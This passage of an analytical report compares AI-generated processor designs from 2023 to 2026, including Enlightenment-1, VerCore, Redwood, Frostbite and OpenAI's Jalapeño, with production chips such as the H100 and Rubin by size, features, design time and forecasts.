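A more radical option is to use fast on-chip memory as main memory, as Groq and Cerebras do in their accelerators. This makes an external memory controller unnecessary for a model's weights. According to *RPU*, a model with 70 billion parameters needs four of Cerebras's wafer-sized chips or hundreds of Groq's processors. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 140 GB, and one Cerebras wafer holds 44 GB.

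Customers accept this trade-off, and racks with NVIDIA's Groq-based chips were in production by August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. But hundreds of chips sharing one model need fast links to each other, which require the same kind of analogue circuits that open tools don't supply.

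## Whether the gap narrowed between 2023 and 2026

The largest AI-made designs are much closer in size to production chips than they were in 2023. But the newest of them exist only as layouts or on FPGAs, so the answer is different if only manufactured chips are compared.

The table lists the main cases in order of announcement. A tilde marks an estimate, and GE stands for gate equivalents. The table includes Jalapeño for comparison because engineers led its design.

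| Design | Designer | Human input | Process | Size | Clock | Main features | Furthest stage of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QTcore-A1, May 2023 | GPT-4 and one engineer | Plan, tests, 125 messages | 130 nm | ~3,000–4,000 GE | 125 kHz | 8-bit accumulator machine, 17 bytes of memory | Manufactured |
| Enlightenment-1, June 2023 | Search program | Instruction set, registers, examples from a working processor | 65 nm | ~190,000 GE | 300 MHz | 32-bit RISC-V, probably no cache | Manufactured, boots Linux |
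| QiMeng-CPU-v2, May 2025 | Search program | As above, plus the superscalar plan | 28 nm (planned) | ~1.6 million GE | Unknown | Four arithmetic units, value prediction | FPGA, boots Linux |
| VerCore, March 2026 | Verkor's agent | 219 words of requirements | Predictive 7 nm | ~48,000 GE | 1.48 GHz | Five-stage RISC-V core, no caches | Layout |
| Jalapeño, June 2026 | OpenAI and Broadcom engineers with AI models | Architecture and most of the design | 3 nm | ~800 mm² | 1.70 GHz | 64 slices, 216 GB of memory | Manufactured samples |
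| Redwood, August 2026 | Architect Labs' AI system | Architecture by two people | FPGA (8 nm projected) | Unknown | 250 MHz | Matrix and vector engines, on-chip network | FPGA, runs language models |
| Frostbite, November 2026 | Architect Labs' agents | Choice of 25 test programs | 7 nm, possibly predictive | 0.792 mm² per quad | 500 MHz | New instruction set, four tiles, level-3 cache | Layout |

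### Ratios to the leading accelerator

NVIDIA's H100, the leading accelerator of 2023, has 80 billion transistors on a die of 814 square millimetres. Enlightenment-1 was the largest AI-made processor announced that year. At four transistors per gate equivalent, the ratio is:

80 billion / (190,000 × 4) ≈ 105,000

Rubin is the reference for 2026, with 336 billion transistors on about 1,600 square millimetres. Architect Labs' main publications on Frostbite give no transistor count, so the estimate starts from its area. A quad completely filled with ASAP7's smallest NAND gates would hold 13.6 million of them, or 54 million transistors. Caches are denser and real layouts have gaps, so the true number could be half or twice that.

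336 billion / 54 million ≈ 6,200

| Comparison | Ratio in 2023 | Ratio in 2026 | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors, largest AI-made design (Enlightenment-1, then Frostbite) | 105,000 | ~6,200 | 17 times smaller |
| Transistors, small processors by language models (QTcore-A1, then VerCore) | ~5.7 million | ~1.8 million | 3 times smaller |
| Transistors, manufactured designs only (Enlightenment-1 in both years) | 105,000 | 440,000 | 4 times larger |
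| Area, largest AI-made design | 2,950 | 2,020 | 1.5 times smaller |
| Area, small processors by language models | ~63,000 | 570,000 | 9 times larger |

Area is a poor measure of progress, as the last row shows. VerCore has about 14 times as many transistors as QTcore-A1 on about a fifth of the silicon, so a comparison by area puts VerCore further behind production processors even though it is the better design.

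The third row is the least certain. The Chinese Academy of Sciences group was preparing QiMeng-CPU-v2 for manufacture in May 2025, and if the chip has since been manufactured, the 2026 ratio would be about 53,000, half that of 2023. Neither Verkor nor Architect Labs had announced a manufactured processor by early December 2026, and TechSpot reported in late November that nothing in the Frostbite project had been fabricated. Nor was there any public report of another agent-designed processor manufactured on an advanced process. Jalapeño comes closest, but AI models rewrote only some of its circuits.

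Production chips became more complex over this period. From the H100 to Rubin, the transistor count grew by a factor of 4.2, because a second die doubled the area and the number of transistors per square millimetre grew by a factor of 2.1. Memory bandwidth grew even faster, from 3.35 to about 22 terabytes per second. AMD's largest server processor went from 128 cores in 2023 to 256. If AI-generated designs had stayed the same size, the gap in transistor count would have grown about fourfold.

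Much of that growth came from repeating the same blocks. The H100's die has 144 copies of its multiprocessor, so each has at most 556 million transistors, compared with 1.5 billion in Rubin. Enlightenment-1 was about 730 times smaller than one H100 multiprocessor. A single Frostbite tile is no more than a quarter of the quad, which makes it at least 110 times smaller than one Rubin multiprocessor. On this measure the gap shrank six- to sevenfold. That is probably a better guide to design work than the factor of 17 in the table, though Enlightenment-1's redundant gates make the 2023 gap look smaller than it was.

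The gap in manufacturing process is harder to express as a ratio. Enlightenment-1's 65 nm process was seven generations behind the H100's 5 nm-class process. Frostbite's 7 nm process is two generations behind Rubin's 3 nm, but it comes from a predictive design kit, which anyone can use to lay out a circuit and which doesn't correspond to a process that factories run. QiMeng-CPU-v2 is planned for a 28 nm process that factories do run, and that process is six generations behind Rubin's.

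AI-made processors progressed most clearly in features. Those of 2023 had one core and no caches, while those of 2026 include an accelerator with its own network and a CPU with shared cache and a compiler. Production chips also gained features, such as 4-bit arithmetic and links fast enough to make two dies work as one, but these are smaller steps than the one from QTcore-A1 to Redwood.

Complete AI-generated designs are barely closer to sale than they were in 2023. Nobody sells QTcore-A1 or Enlightenment-1, and neither Redwood nor Frostbite has been sent for fabrication. OpenAI plans to deploy Jalapeño at gigawatt scale over several generations. One gigawatt can power at most 1.4 million chips at 700 watts each, and a company ordering that many needs far more evidence than a layout or an FPGA can provide. The main advance has been in parts of chips, where AI-written circuits have reached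 Jalapeño and AMD's design files.

### Dating an AI-made chip by an old one

Announcements often compare an AI-made processor to an old commercial one. Halfacree called Enlightenment-1 "486-like" in a headline, its successor was compared to the Cortex-A53, and Verkor compared VerCore to a Celeron. These comparisons suggest measuring the gap as the number of years between an AI-made chip and the commercial chip it equals.

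The 80486SX dates from 1991, so by that measure Enlightenment-1 was 32 years behind in 2023. Arm announced the Cortex-A53 in 2012, so QiMeng-CPU-v2 was 13 years behind in 2025. VerCore matched a chip from 2009, which put it 17 years behind in 2026. If AI-made chips had kept advancing at the 2023–2025 rate, they would have caught up with commercial processors around the middle of 2026.

The measure fails because each comparison rests on one small benchmark, and other reasonable choices give very different years.

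| Design | Usual match | Another possible match | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlightenment-1 | 80486SX, 1991 | Intel 386, 1985 | Intel's own launch scores for the 486 |
| QiMeng-CPU-v2 | Cortex-A53, 2012 | 100 MHz Pentium, 1994 | Buffers of 1 KB instead of 2 KB |
| VerCore | Celeron SU2300, 2009 | Intel 286 or 386, 1982–1985 | Transistor count instead of CoreMark |
| VerCore | Celeron SU2300, 2009 | RP2040, 2021 | A 130 nm process instead of ASAP7 |

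Enlightenment-1's Dhrystone score is less than half the lowest score Intel published for the 486 in 1989, and is closer to that of a fast 386. Based on its designers' own tests, QiMeng-CPU-v2 would complete only about 340,000 Dhrystone repetitions per second if its buffer were half the size, about as many as a 100 MHz Pentium.

Two other ways of matching VerCore to a commercial chip shift its equivalent year in opposite directions. Its 190,000 transistors put it between the 286, with 134,000, and the 386, with 275,000. If it slowed down at 130 nm by a factor of 12, as Hsu's core did, its CoreMark score would drop from 3,261 to about 270, a little below that of one core of the RP2040. Raspberry Pi released that microcontroller in 2021, 12 years after the chip that VerCore matches at its original speed. Old and new commercial chips overlap in performance, so the equivalent year depends on which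 chip the writer picks.

A match in performance is also weak evidence of a match in features. The 486 had an on-chip cache and memory management in 1989, and VerCore has neither. No equivalent year can be calculated for Frostbite because Architect Labs won't name the core it used for comparison. Redwood would be only three years behind the Jetson Orin Nano of 2023, but that estimate uses projected figures and compares only how well the chips run language models.

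### Size, supervision and speed

Companies that make AI-generated designs say the designs have become larger, need less human help and take less time to produce. The evidence is strong for the increase in size, mixed for the reduction in human help and weak for the time savings.

The best evidence of growth comes from teams that published more than one design. The Chinese Academy of Sciences group's designs grew more than eightfold in two years, from about 190,000 gate equivalents to 1.6 million, with the same basic method. Verkor moved from VerCore to the attention accelerator VerTQ within about half a year. A core like VerCore typically needs a few thousand lookup tables on an FPGA, while the smaller version of VerTQ needs about 500,000.

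Larger designs are no longer limited to funded companies either. *openTPU*, by FeSens, describes an open-source accelerator developed by AI that runs several small language models on an FPGA card. The repository also contains the instruction set, a simulator, a compiler and a profiler, so outsiders can inspect the design, which they can't yet do with Redwood. openTPU is smaller than Redwood, since even the largest FPGA in the Kintex-7 family it uses has fewer than 300,000 lookup tables.

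People now do less of the detailed work. Pearce pasted error messages into a chat window for QTcore-A1, while the agents of 2026 ran the tools and corrected their own mistakes. People still do the work before and after the run. Krishna and colleagues found that the requirements had to be "extremely deliberate, tight, and verifiable/measurable", and Redwood's two architects settled its structure in advance. Frostbite delegated the most to agents, which chose the architecture too. But Enlightenment-1 needed no engineer in the loop as early as 2021, because its human input came through the examples. So far, the designs with the least human input are also the least proven, and the one chip close to commercial use, Jalapeño, took nearly 100 people at OpenAI alone.

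Design time has, if anything, increased:

| Design | Reported time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|
| Enlightenment-1 | Under 5 hours | Generating the core's logic |
| QTcore-A1 | 22.8 hours | Access to GPT-4, limited by OpenAI's message cap |
| VerCore | 12 hours | Requirements to layout |
| VerTQ | 80 hours | Google's paper to FPGA layout |
| Redwood | Under 2 weeks | Finished specification to working FPGA |
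| Jalapeño | About 16 months | First hiring to tapeout |

These times can't be compared directly because they start and stop at different points. VerCore's 12 hours was also partly a budget decision. Krishna and colleagues write that the agent could have run indefinitely and that they stopped it after a certain number of tokens. The time needed for a design of a given size has probably fallen, since Hsu's agent needed less than three hours for four runs on small cores. But nobody has repeated one fixed task each year from 2023 to 2026.

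Companies and journalists often choose a baseline that makes the saving look larger. Tom's Hardware called VerCore's 12 hours "orders of magnitude faster" than the 18 to 36 months typical of commercial chips, but those chips have billions of transistors. The roughly 5,000 working hours that the Chinese group gave for a small core would be a fairer baseline. In 凤凰网's *20岁辍学生用AI两周造芯，性能超英伟达Orin，获1.6亿融资* (2026), Architect Labs' chief executive, Ebrahim Hussain, contrasts Redwood's two weeks with the usual year or more, hundreds of millions of dollars and about a hundred specialists. However, Redwood's two weeks ended with an FPGA rather than the chip that customers can buy at the end of the usual process.

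The order of the designs depends on whether they are dated by announcement or by tapeout, when a design is sent to the factory. Enlightenment-1, the larger design, was announced a month after the tiny QTcore-A1 but taped out about a year and a half before it. A chart by announcement date therefore shows rapid growth in the spring of 2023, while a chart by tapeout date shows the larger design first. Neither chart would track the progress of a single technology, because the two designs came from unrelated methods. The public record also favors successes, because companies rarely announce failed runs.

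Tests that give several models the same task, such as OpenAI's on PicoRV32 and Ibex, avoid these problems and show fast improvement. But they only compare models on small cores, so they can't show how far a complete AI-made chip is from Rubin.

### Forecasts and their grounds

Krishna and colleagues predict that teams with tools like theirs will tape out the most complex chips in 3 to 6 months. They expect design teams to remain, but the 100 or more people who now work on one design would split into groups that each take a different idea from concept to layout. Experienced engineers would spend their time on judgement instead of operating tools. They also expect companies to start verification earlier, so that the agent has a test of the whole design before it writes any RTL.

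Their grounds are VerCore and the repairs to a 13-stage out-of-order processor, for which they published no details. They also mention the main difficulty, Amdahl's law, which limits the overall gain from speeding up only part of a job. If agents make a share p of a 24-month project 20 times as fast, the new duration in months is:

24 × (1 − p + p/20)

The project still takes 12.6 months if half the work is accelerated, 5.8 months if 80% is, and 3.5 months if 90% is. The forecast therefore requires agents to take over nearly all the work, including verification, timing closure and the integration of licensed blocks. Human review was already the main bottleneck in Verkor's second version, and the time some steps take depends on how fast the EDA tools run.

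Jalapeño is a partial test of Verkor's forecast. It took roughly 16 months from first hiring to tapeout, which SemiAnalysis calls extremely fast. OpenAI counts nine months from the first RTL, and even that is longer than Verkor's upper limit. But OpenAI's team did most of that work with the models of 2024 and 2025, so a chip started today could take less time. Verkor doesn't say by what year its forecast should come true.

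Verkor's less dramatic prediction has better support. Krishna and colleagues expect companies to make chips for products that now sell too few units to justify the design cost. A small controller on an old process does not need a 3 nm layout, and agents already produce cores of the right size. Manufacturing on an old process is much cheaper than a leading-edge tapeout, so a company could afford a failed first attempt.

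Architect Labs expects "every class of chip we know today" to go through fundamental architectural shifts as AI systems improve, including data-centre CPUs, accelerators and network chips. It bases this on Frostbite and on the argument that single-core performance has largely stalled since the early 2000s. Progress has slowed but not stopped, and AMD claims a sizeable gain for Zen 6c. Architect Labs also leaves software out of its forecast. Customers have to rewrite or recompile their programs for a new architecture, so it must be good enough to justify that work, and many well-designed processors have failed for lack of software. Agents that can also port programs easily would weaken this objection, and Architect Labs' system already writes kernels for its own hardware.

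In Architect Labs' announcement, Sunil Shenoy, a former senior vice president at Intel, called Redwood "a genuine paradigm shift" and recalled that four decades ago one or two engineers could design a chip. The startup published this endorsement itself, and Redwood has not been manufactured. *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times*, published by Tom's Hardware, covers a system that the startup Cognichip launched in September 2026 and that is meant to cut design time from months to days. Cognichip's product chief, Stelios Diamantidis, says the company has more than ten million training samples, many of them synthetic, and that the system verifies its own designs. The training data could help with the scarcity of public chip code. Self-verification is a weaker argument because the circuit and its tests can share a mistake.

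The sceptics mostly doubt the timetable. NVIDIA's Bill Dally thinks designing a graphics processor from a prompt is a long way off, and chip designers who read Tom's Hardware thought VerCore was too simple to prove much. Peddie is cautious about Redwood but thinks it is useful to companies that want to see how designing hardware and software together could change. Academic tests give stronger grounds for doubt. Even the best agent failed most of DVBench's verification tasks, and the three largest layouts in *OpenLayout* broke design rules, though newer models may already do better.

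Verkor agrees with part of the criticism. Krishna and colleagues write that experienced human architects will remain essential, and they dismiss "vibe chip design" for products that ship in the millions.
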